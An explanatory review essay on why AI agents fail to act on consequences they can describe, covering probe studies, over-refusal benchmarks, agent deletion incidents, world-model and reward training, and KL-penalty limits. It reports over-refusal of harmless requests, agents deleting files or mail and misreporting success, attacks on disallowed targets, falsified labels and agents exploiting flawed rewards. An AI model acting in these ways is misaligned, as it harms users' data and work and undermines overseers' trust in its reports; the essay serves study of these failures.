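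The models might have lost the information by the time they chose an action. To check, Chen and colleagues trained a probe on each model's internal activity while it was judging, then applied it to the activity while the model was choosing. Given a random prohibited case and a random permitted one, the probe would rank them correctly 76% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are for the layer of each model where the probe worked best. They suggest that the models had kept much of the information.

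It had little influence on what the models chose, however. Chen and colleagues found a change to a model's internal activity that pushed its verdict strongly towards BLOCK. Making the same change while the model was choosing moved its preference only 1% to 4% as much as a change designed to shift preferences. But when the researchers put a BLOCK verdict into the text the model read, its preference shifted strongly. This may be why a separate check works so well, since the checker's criticism also reaches the agent as text. The experiment measured preferences among a few listed actions, so it is weaker evidence about long tasks.

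A medical study, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), found a similar pattern in a smaller Qwen model. A probe could separate hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly, with a ranking score of 98.2%, but the model's written answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper reports a gap of 53 percentage points between these figures, but the gap is not meaningful because the first figure measures how well the probe ranks cases and the second is the share of hazards identified.

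### Alarming words and harmful results

A model can also be too cautious because it reacts to a request's wording. Some assistants refuse to explain how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a program, because of the word "kill". Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, call this consequence-blindness, meaning that a model decides by how a request sounds and neglects what an answer would lead to. The term describes how a finished model behaves, while consequence-blind training is a way of producing a model, and either can occur without the other.

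Wu and colleagues built each test request from a background sentence and a question. The background sounds either alarming or neutral, and answering the question would be either harmful or harmless. They wrote 150 groups of four requests, one for each combination, or 600 in total. A model that decides based on consequences should treat the alarming and neutral versions alike.

None of the 12 models consistently acted on the consequences they could describe. They refused between 5% and 65% of the harmless requests that sounded alarming. They also answered some harmful requests that sounded neutral, and the models that refused fewer harmless requests tended to answer more of these. A low refusal rate on harmless requests is therefore not enough to show that a model considers consequences, because a model that never refuses anything would also have a low rate.

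According to Wu and colleagues, models trained to reason before answering are more consequence-blind, mainly because they refuse more harmless requests. Their figures support this for Qwen3-30B, whose ordinary version refused 38% of these requests and whose reasoning version refused 57%. But four other reasoning models refused fewer than 10%.

Instructions to consider consequences made only a small difference. On a separate set of harmless requests with sensitive words, a small Qwen model answered 50% when told to consider consequences, 46% when given a general safety instruction, and 66% with neither instruction. Further training on 4,000 examples of written reasoning about consequences raised the 66% to 71%, but slightly lowered the share that a Mistral model answered. All the models tested were fairly small, and GPT-4o helped write the 600 requests and judged the responses.

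Excessive caution also appears when models have to make decisions. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer treatment and found that in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases they had the relevant knowledge but did not commit to a decision. The most cautious models did this most often. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did this least often, but mainly because it committed more readily, often to the wrong decision.

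### An agent that wiped its own email

Simulated tools cannot show what happens when an agent misjudges a real system. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave each of six agents a server, an email account and an unrestricted command line. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

One agent, Ash, ran on the open model Kimi K2.5. A researcher who was not its owner emailed it a fictional password and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After some discussion, it suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm.

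Ash then carried out the reset and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. Ash had deleted only the email setup on its own server, which its owner had to reinstall by hand.

Shapira and colleagues compare this to the frame problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to work out what an action changes and what it leaves the same. Ash was wrong about both, because the reset left the message intact and wiped out the owner's email setup. The researchers conclude that Ash did not understand how its actions affected the wider system. But Ash called the option "nuclear" and asked for confirmation, though from the wrong person. This suggests that the model did represent the reset as drastic, even though it was wrong about what the reset would achieve.

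Another agent refused to reveal its owner's Social Security number but later sent a researcher an email that included it. The owner and the number were fictional, but a real disclosure of this kind can't be undone. Shapira and colleagues chose these cases to show that such failures exist, so the cases can't show how common the failures are.

### Have newer models improved?

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,249 situations made by editing 157 records of agents at work. Many of the edits change an action's consequences but not the request. For example, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight, and the computer is running either video-editing software or an intensive-care monitor. The best test of whether a model chooses by consequences would change only the outcome, and these edits come close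 to that.

When the agent could carry out the request safely, the leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases. When it could not, and should have stopped, asked or suggested something else, the leading models acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of cases, and other general-purpose open models in 58% to 83%.

Shang and colleagues also rated how well each model's written reasoning identified the risk. Models usually acted more safely when they had identified it, and unsafe actions most often followed reasoning that never mentioned it. But Llama 3.1 8B acted unsafely about half the time even when it had explicitly described the harm that would follow.

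Some edits removed any chance for a person to stop the action before it took effect. This makes a mistake more serious, so a model that chooses by consequences should become more careful. Instead, 45 of 86 previously safe actions became unsafe. But in one such case, the user had approved sharing customer data in advance and then become unavailable, so the models may have relied on that approval. Language models judged all these results, and in a check on 84 actions, a panel of these models agreed with people about safety 79% of the time.

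*AURA-Eval* and Tang and colleagues use different situations and pass marks, so their results cannot be compared directly, but individual cases still look similar. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes how Gemini 3 Flash carried out a mass deletion without asking for confirmation or mentioning that it was irreversible, and reported it as a success.

Developers also publish tests of destructive actions in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In mid-2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol avoided overwriting users' data in 83% of difficult test tasks, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. In one case from the same card, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it picked three others, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. OpenAI found that in coding tasks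 the model tended to treat actions as allowed unless someone had clearly prohibited them.

Some users then lost files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the investor Matt Shumer said Sol had deleted almost everything on his Mac, and that his screenshot showed it running `rm -rf`. OpenAI confirmed a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 mishandled the `$HOME` variable and wiped the user's home directory. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* quotes the company as calling this "an honest mistake".

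GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did much better than Sol in tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The tests used realistic workplace software and ambiguous instructions, but there was always a safe way to finish the task. Astra took a destructive action in 0.0% of cases and Sol in 2.9%. Unintended outcomes of any kind, such as an unauthorised payment, occurred in 3.4% of cases for Astra and 18.8% for Sol. With a written policy on when to ask for approval, Sol's rates fell to 0.0% for destructive actions and 8.0% for all unintended outcomes. Sol is a weak baseline, however, because it had been much worse in this respect than Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on LessWrong.

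OpenAI also had both models redo the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks. A monitoring model flagged seriously unwanted behaviour in 34 cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. The possibility of being in a test came up in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of tasks and in Sol's in 2.8%, but excluding the tasks where it came up for either model hardly changed the comparison of flagged cases.

The same card reports more direct tests of whether Astra acts on what it knows. The UK AI Security Institute gave it simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In a group of runs that were likely to go wrong, Astra always considered in its reasoning which targets the exercise allowed, yet it often went on to attack others. Astra attacked targets that weren't allowed in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they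 ruled it out more clearly. But Astra often reasoned that the environment might be a simulation, which it was, so it may not have expected any real harm.

In the other test, the safety organisation Apollo Research had Astra label data for a simulated study of AI welfare. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When Apollo explained in the prompt what harm inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. This is some evidence that the expected outcome can change what a current model does, at least when someone states it in the prompt.

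Leading models therefore now take destructive actions less often in tests, at least where a safe way to do the task exists. It is less clear that the gap between describing consequences and acting on them has narrowed, because none of these newer tests has a model judge a risk in a record and then act in the same situation, as Tang and colleagues' test did.

### Why models don't use what they know

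Missing knowledge explains some of the failures. Sol could presumably have described deleting a home directory as a disaster, but it did not predict that its own command would delete one. Likewise, Ash did not predict that the email would survive the reset. Both models could describe consequences in general but failed to forecast them in a particular situation. Even great caution about known dangers would not necessarily have prevented these failures, although a rule to ask the owner first might have.

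There is stronger evidence that models often have the relevant information but don't use it. A model can identify its own unsafe proposals when used as a checker, and Chen and colleagues could read the relevant information from a model's internal activity while it was choosing the prohibited action. The most common failure in *AURA-Eval* is reasoning that never mentions the risk, which could happen either because the model didn't use information it had or because it didn't detect the risk.

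Sometimes a model takes a harmful action even though its knowledge of the harm is active at the time. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that Mythos 5 represented these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. Reminding the model of the danger might not help in such a case, because the model gives the task more weight than the harm.

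Post-training may explain both why models fail to use their knowledge and why they override it. Tang and colleagues suspect that developers had done most of their safety training on conversations, so the safe behavior did not carry over to work with tools. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) similarly treats restraint as a missing skill that developers could teach through post-training.

Astra's results fit this explanation, since OpenAI trained it to be careful with consequential actions. But OpenAI also changed many other things, including the pre-training data, so nobody can tell from the system card how much this training contributed. More training for agent work does not always help. Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 did, and OpenAI suspects this was partly because Sol pursued its task more persistently.

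## Does training on outcomes supply what imitation leaves out?

Imitation never tests a model's forecast of what its own command would do, and never makes a command more likely because its result was good. Developers can add both kinds of feedback after pre-training. They can improve the forecasts by training the model on records of an agent at work to predict what the environment shows after each action. They can improve the results by having the agent attempt a task and rewarding it according to the outcome. Sutton's case for learning from experience involves both kinds of feedback, but they act on different parts of a model, and a model can gain from one without the other.

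### What each kind of training scores

Training a model to predict the observation that follows each command scores only its predictions of what commands do (its world model), not its choice of commands (its policy). Pre-training on terminal logs also scores such predictions, but other people wrote the commands in those logs. An agent's own records also include its typical mistakes and what followed them. But predicting a command's effects better does not necessarily change how likely the model is to issue it.

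Reward training works on the policy. Let $w$ be a whole session and $R(w)$ its reward. The algorithm adjusts the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p_\theta}[R(w)] = \mathbb{E}[R(w)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w)]$$

Training on outcomes makes sessions with high rewards more likely, whether or not a person would have typed the same commands. Pre-training has no reward term, so it does not take the consequences of an output into account.

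When the agent deletes `old_exports` with `rm -rf`, the command prints nothing, whether the directory holds junk or the data for tonight's billing run. A model trained to predict the next observation can therefore predict the blank response perfectly and learn nothing about the billing run. A reward could reflect the failed run, but only if somebody waits until the next morning to compute it. Even then, the reward is one number for the whole session and doesn't show which of fifty commands caused the failure.

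A widely used algorithm called GRPO gets more out of such rewards by comparing several attempts at the same task. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the attempt's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

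### Better predictions, similar actions

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested whether agents that learn to predict better also act better. Their main environment was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in a garbage can. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small chat model, on recorded steps of another model doing such tasks. For each step, Qwen read the history and the action, reasoned in writing and predicted what the environment would report next. A program scored how close the prediction was in meaning to a target text, and GRPO used this score as the reward.

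In one version, training rewarded the model for predicting what the environment reported. In another, it rewarded the model for predicting the environment's report from a different step. In a third, a coin flip set the reward. None of the versions rewarded success at the household tasks.

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Success in one attempt | Success at least once in 64 | One attempt, no list of actions |
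|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| True targets | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% |
| Mismatched targets | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% |

(The agent chose from a list of allowed actions, except in the last column.)

Training on true targets more than tripled success in one attempt. But training on mismatched targets produced 89% of that gain, even though it made the model's predictions much worse, and training on coin flips produced 73%.

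The untrained agent's main problem was poor habits rather than a lack of knowledge about kitchens. It failed to produce an action that the environment could carry out on 63% of its steps, and it spent a quarter of its steps repeating the same loop. After any of the three kinds of training, these figures fell to 14–20% and 2–3%. The trained agents also considered alternatives and switched actions more often. These habits help even when a model is wrong about what an action will do. In one run, a model trained on mismatched targets held an apple in front of an open microwave and reasoned that heating it there wouldn't work. It considered the stove, tried the microwave anyway, and went on to complete the task. It is less clear how a coin flip can improve habits, since on average it favours no response over another.

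Che and colleagues also measured how strongly each model preferred the real next report to a wrong one at 710 fixed decision points. The preference was 9.19 nats stronger in the model trained on true targets than in the one trained on mismatched targets. A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, so this difference multiplies the odds by nearly 10,000. But after reasoning in writing, the two models chose similar actions, so the large difference in prediction did not carry over to action.

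True targets gave the best results in a single attempt when the agent could choose its action from a list. Without the list, they gave the worst results of the three, perhaps because knowing what an action does doesn't help the agent think of it. These results come from small models. In ScienceWorld, a harder simulation of science experiments, even the trained versions succeeded in fewer than 2% of single attempts. Che and colleagues also cite a study of Rubik's cubes in which models that represented the cube's state more accurately gained more from later reward training. Better prediction may therefore help prepare a model for reward training, even where it changes little by itself.

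### Whether the result is good news

A prediction of the next report leaves open whether that report brings the agent closer to its goal. In a household task, opening a cabinet may produce a long list of irrelevant objects, while heating a mug produces one short line that decides whether the task can succeed. A score for matching the text doesn't reflect this difference. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, add the missing judgement with a critic, a network that estimates the probability of eventual success from any state. If $V(s)$ is that probability, the value of action $a$ is

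$$Q(s, a) = \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, a]$$

where $s'$ is the state after the action. For actions the agent hasn't taken, a world model predicts $s'$ and the critic values the prediction. On the server, the critic might give the predicted state after the deletion a value of 0.3 and the state after listing the scheduled jobs 0.7. The agent should then list the jobs first, although listing them frees no space.

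Gao and colleagues first tried this in ALFWorld without changing the agent. At each step the agent proposed four actions, and the researchers compared ways of choosing among them. The agent succeeded in 56.9% of games when a majority vote chose the action. Choosing the action with the best predicted result raised this to 61.7% with an untrained world model and 66.4% with a trained one. Using the real results, taken from a copy of the game, raised it to 70.4%.

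This is close to a direct test of choosing by consequences, because only the rule for choosing changed, while the agent and its method of generating proposals stayed the same. It also qualifies Che and colleagues' finding, because nothing in their training linked predictions to choices. Here, better predictions improved the outcome because the critic used them to compare actions.

Both parts of the system had limits. The trained world model exactly predicted 99.7% of reports that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. The critic ranked 57% of action pairs correctly overall, but it correctly ranked 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action always led to success in repeated trials and the other never did. Gao and colleagues therefore used real outcomes to decide how much weight to give the critic's comparisons.

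Adding the comparisons to ordinary reward training raised success from 63.5% to 87.5% in ALFWorld and from 39.3% to 52.9% in ScienceWorld. Some other improvements to reward training did equally well in ALFWorld, so such gains don't require valuing predicted results. The finished agent acts without the world model or the critic. It more often completes preparatory steps, such as cleaning a plate before putting it away, but it could do so from habit or because it anticipates the result.

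Failed attempts are useful for teaching a model to predict, even when the model shouldn't imitate them. In *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with robot hands controlled by models that predict both the next video frames and the next movements. In simulation, they restarted each failed attempt from successively later moments to find the last one from which the robot still sometimes succeeded. They paired a success with a failure from that moment. The model learned to predict the video of both but to imitate only the successful movements. When an attempt stalled, the system steered the model towards movements it associated with success.

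This training raised one model's average success on five simulated tasks from 64.5% to 81.2%, compared with 70.1% for a simpler method that also learned from video of failures. Another model improved only from 80.7% to 82.3%, but the simpler method made it worse. On real robots, success rose from 20.6% to 28.9% after two rounds of training. All of the gain came from the 29 combinations of hand, object and position in which the robot had succeeded at least once before. The robot never succeeded in the other 43 combinations, either before or after training.

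### Purchases that fail in the real shop

World models can also replace the environment during reward training, which saves time and avoids irreversible mistakes. The agent then trains on the model's predictions, so any error in them may affect what it learns.

Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, trained agents in WebShop, a test environment where an agent has to find and buy an item with the requested features. One agent practised in the real WebShop program and another in a simulation run by a language model, which wrote the web pages and decided whether each purchase met the request. After 120 rounds of training, the first agent succeeded in 65.0% of real test tasks and the second in 51.5%.

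To see what had gone wrong, Mao and colleagues repeated simulated purchases in the real program. After 30 rounds of simulated training, 37 of 1,024 attempts were false successes, which the simulator accepted and the real program did not. After 75 rounds, 131 were. The opposite error, a good purchase that the simulator rejected, stayed at 8 to 12. The simulator had not changed, so its perplexity on any fixed set of shopping records was the same. The agent had moved towards the simulator's mistakes, because training rewarded every purchase the simulator accepted.

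The harm an error does depends on the other attempts in its group. Suppose two of eight equally long attempts succeed, and the simulator wrongly accepts a third. The false success should have an advantage of −0.58 but gets +1.29, and the advantage of the real successes falls from 1.73 to 1.29. Training now encourages the bad purchase as strongly as the good ones. But if all eight purchases would fail and the simulator accepts them all, every advantage is zero, as it would be with the correct labels, so the errors don't affect training.

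In an extreme case of this from another environment, a program and a language model judged the same 1,152 attempts and gave different verdicts on 1,147. Yet in 139 of the 144 groups, every advantage was zero whichever judge's verdicts were used.

A predictor's average accuracy was also a poor guide to how well it chose which attempts to check. Mao and colleagues selected groups for checking with several predictors of whether a simulated attempt would succeed in the real shop. A simple classifier based on word counts was right 73.6% of the time, and two neural networks about 90%, yet checking changed the advantages more in the groups the classifier selected. In training, correcting only the false successes in half of the groups raised real success from 45.0% to 60.5%, while correcting only the false failures raised it to 52.5%. Most of these comparisons rest on single training runs, and false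 failures were the more common error in ALFWorld, so the shop figures may not hold elsewhere.

### New ability or old ability?

For mathematics and code, developers often don't need a simulator, because a program can check the model's solutions and reward the correct ones. They commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. With $\pi_0$ for that model, $\pi$ for the new one, $r(y)$ for the reward of response $y$ and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, training maximises

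$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The same formula covers rewards based on people's preferences, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, since only the source of the reward differs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible policy:

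$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The trained model is therefore the original model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If the original gives correct solutions a probability of 1%, a reward of 1 with $\beta = 0.2$ multiplies their odds by about 148, which raises their probability to 60%. If the original probability is one in a billion, it rises only to about one in seven million.

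Training on outcomes may add new abilities or only draw out those that pre-training put there. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared reward-trained models with their base models on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The reward-trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but when both had many attempts, the base models solved more of the problems at least once. A perplexity analysis also indicated that the base models could already be expected to sample the solutions that the reward-trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit on reasoning ability. Training a model to imitate a stronger one could raise its ability above that limit.

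Solving a problem at least once in many attempts is an imperfect measure of ability, however. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses will include it 63% of the time. The measure can also rise through changes that have little to do with reasoning. In ALFWorld, training with rewards assigned by coin flip raised the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts from 56% to 87%, apparently mainly by breaking bad habits.

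Whether a solution is "already in the base model" is also a matter of degree. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a trivial sense it could already produce any proof. With a weak enough penalty, the formula would make even a one-in-a-billion solution common. In practice, training can reinforce only what the model samples. If a problem needs about a billion attempts and the model makes eight, all eight will almost certainly fail and the advantages will be zero.

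One way around this is to start with problems the model sometimes solves and move to harder ones as it improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take models beyond what their base models can do. Each stage only reweights the model from the previous stage, but many stages can lead to solutions that the original model would almost never sample.

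The two answers have similar implications for perplexity. If Yue and colleagues are right, a base model's probabilities show what reward training could bring out, though perplexity, which averages over ordinary text, may not. If reward training can move the limit, the base model's probabilities show less of what it could bring out. In both cases, how often a model picks the correct solution after reward training depends on the reward as well as on pre-training.

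### Where success is easy to check

Agents trained partly on outcomes have improved quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks that people have also completed and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities models need for AI research and development are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. On METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. METR added much longer tasks in the update and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially. If the chance of a fatal error is the same in every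 hour of a task, an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks has a 50% chance of such an error per hour, while one that completes half of its eight-hour tasks has only about an 8% chance. Compounding error, whatever its effect on pure imitators, has not kept these agents from completing longer and longer tasks.

The agents do worse on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to the article, this is because reinforcement learning has driven the gains in code and mathematics, and it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

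Many consequences, like the failure of the nightly billing run, are slow to confirm. Training on outcomes therefore teaches an agent about the outcomes someone measures, and long tasks with automatic tests don't show how it handles unmeasured ones. METR's results also can't show how much of the progress is due to rewards, since developers improved pre-training over the same period.

### Beliefs and aims

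The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that prediction and reward serve fundamentally different functions. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, he asks how an AI system could find actions that achieve something very difficult, when random actions almost never would. He sees two workable answers, which are to imitate people who know what to do or to search for actions that lead to the intended results. He calls the second consequentialism.

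Byrnes argues that today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, so they also take on people's ordinary decency. But to keep inventing new fields without human help, a system would need a way to decide which of its new ideas and plans to keep. In the discussion below the post, he argues that prediction cannot provide one. Surprising observations correct a system's beliefs, but they don't determine what it should do in a domain where there is nobody to imitate. He thinks the system's aim would have to come from something else, which would in effect be an objective to maximise.

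The experiments on household tasks fit the first part of this argument. Che and colleagues changed a model's predictions without much changing its actions, and Gao and colleagues turned predictions into better choices by adding an estimate of success. Neither result is evidence for or against the rest of his argument, that a system driven by an objective will be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it. He says a rule such as "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", because only detected lies lower the reward.

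Several readers objected. One pointed out that reward training makes up a growing share of how developers build language models, so older evidence that abilities come mostly from imitation may soon be out of date. Byrnes's evidence includes 2025 results from Yue and colleagues. He replied to another reader that the importance of reward training depends on how far it dilutes the influence of pre-training, not on how much computing power it takes.

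Another objection was that people plan by consequences and are mostly not ruthless, so a model might learn their restraint along with their way of planning. Developers could also keep training a model's character while it learns. Byrnes replied that human kindness depends on innate social drives that nobody yet knows how to build into a reward. He thinks character training works because the model is still close to human text, in which people who promise honesty are usually honest, so he expects it to work less well as training moves the model further from that text.

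A third reader noted that the chess computer Deep Blue considered only the board, so although it would not have given up a pawn to save humanity, it would not have bribed a judge either. Byrnes accepts that narrow systems can be safe in this way, but doubts that a system able to run a company would be so narrow.

Nobody can yet test his prediction about superintelligence, but there is already good evidence for the weaker claim that an agent can choose actions by their consequences and still serve a badly specified reward. Suppose that developers reward an agent for the free disk space at the end of its session. The agent correctly predicts that deleting `old_exports` will free 40 gigabytes and make the billing run fail, and it deletes the directory to free the space. If someone switches the billing run to another directory, the agent still deletes `old_exports`. By that test it seems indifferent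 to consequences, but it is indifferent only to those that don't affect its reward. The shopping agents in Mao and colleagues' simulator had a similar problem, since they were rewarded for the simulator's approval and not for a purchase that met the request.

### Staying close to the imitator

The penalty for moving away from the base model is meant to limit this danger. If people would never do something terrible, a good model of people should give it a very low probability, and a rewarded agent would incur a large penalty for doing it. Cohen and Hutter consider pure imitation safe, but in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), written with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, they conclude that this protection is unreliable when the base model is a predictor.

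The penalty is flawed because it measures the agent's divergence from the base model, which only approximates the people it imitates. Suppose administrators never wipe a server's backups, but the base model is uncertain about this and gives the action a probability of 1/1000. An agent that always wipes the backups has a divergence of $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, from the base model, but an infinite divergence from the administrators.

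More data doesn't remove the problem, because new situations keep arising. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal predictor that weighs every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to shorter programs. Take any explanation $\nu$ of how people behave. A slightly longer program $\nu'$ behaves exactly like $\nu$ until some event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns a high reward. Until the event happens, both programs fit the data equally well. If $\nu'$ is $\Delta$ bits longer, the predictor has to give it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of $\nu$. An agent can therefore switch to seeking reward after the event while its total divergence from the predictor stays at about $\Delta$ bits, however long it continues. For $\Delta = 20$, that total is 13.9 nats.

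Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on Mixtral, an open base model. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation, and an agent wrote the teacher's. The agent earned a higher reward when a small classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. The agent's total divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, so the agent reliably received a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the agent's first few turns. Once the conversation consisted of empty lines, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing to say nothing added almost no divergence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the teacher written by untrained Mixtral 89% of the time.

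A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent when a student says "I didn't want to bother you". They advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token. A budget of 20 nats averages less than 0.08 per token over the whole conversation, but it was enough to change the teacher's behaviour completely. The experiment does not confirm the whole theory, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, and both the agent and Mixtral are weak by current standards.

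As a remedy, they propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every explanation of people's behaviour that is still plausible and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. Suppose three plausible explanations assign deleting a directory probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and assign checking the scheduled jobs first probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 1. The imitator assigns 0 to deleting and 0.7 to checking, and with the remaining probability of 0.3 it hands the decision to a person. If one of the explanations is true, an agent with a limited budget cannot do anything that people would never do.

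The agent needs to ask for help less often over time, but staying this close to human behaviour might also make it miss solutions that no person would think of. No one yet knows a practical way to build such an imitator. Training on log loss works against this closeness, because it heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something a person then does. A model with very low perplexity therefore has to keep some probability on actions it has never seen anyone take, and an agent trained on reward can exploit that probability.
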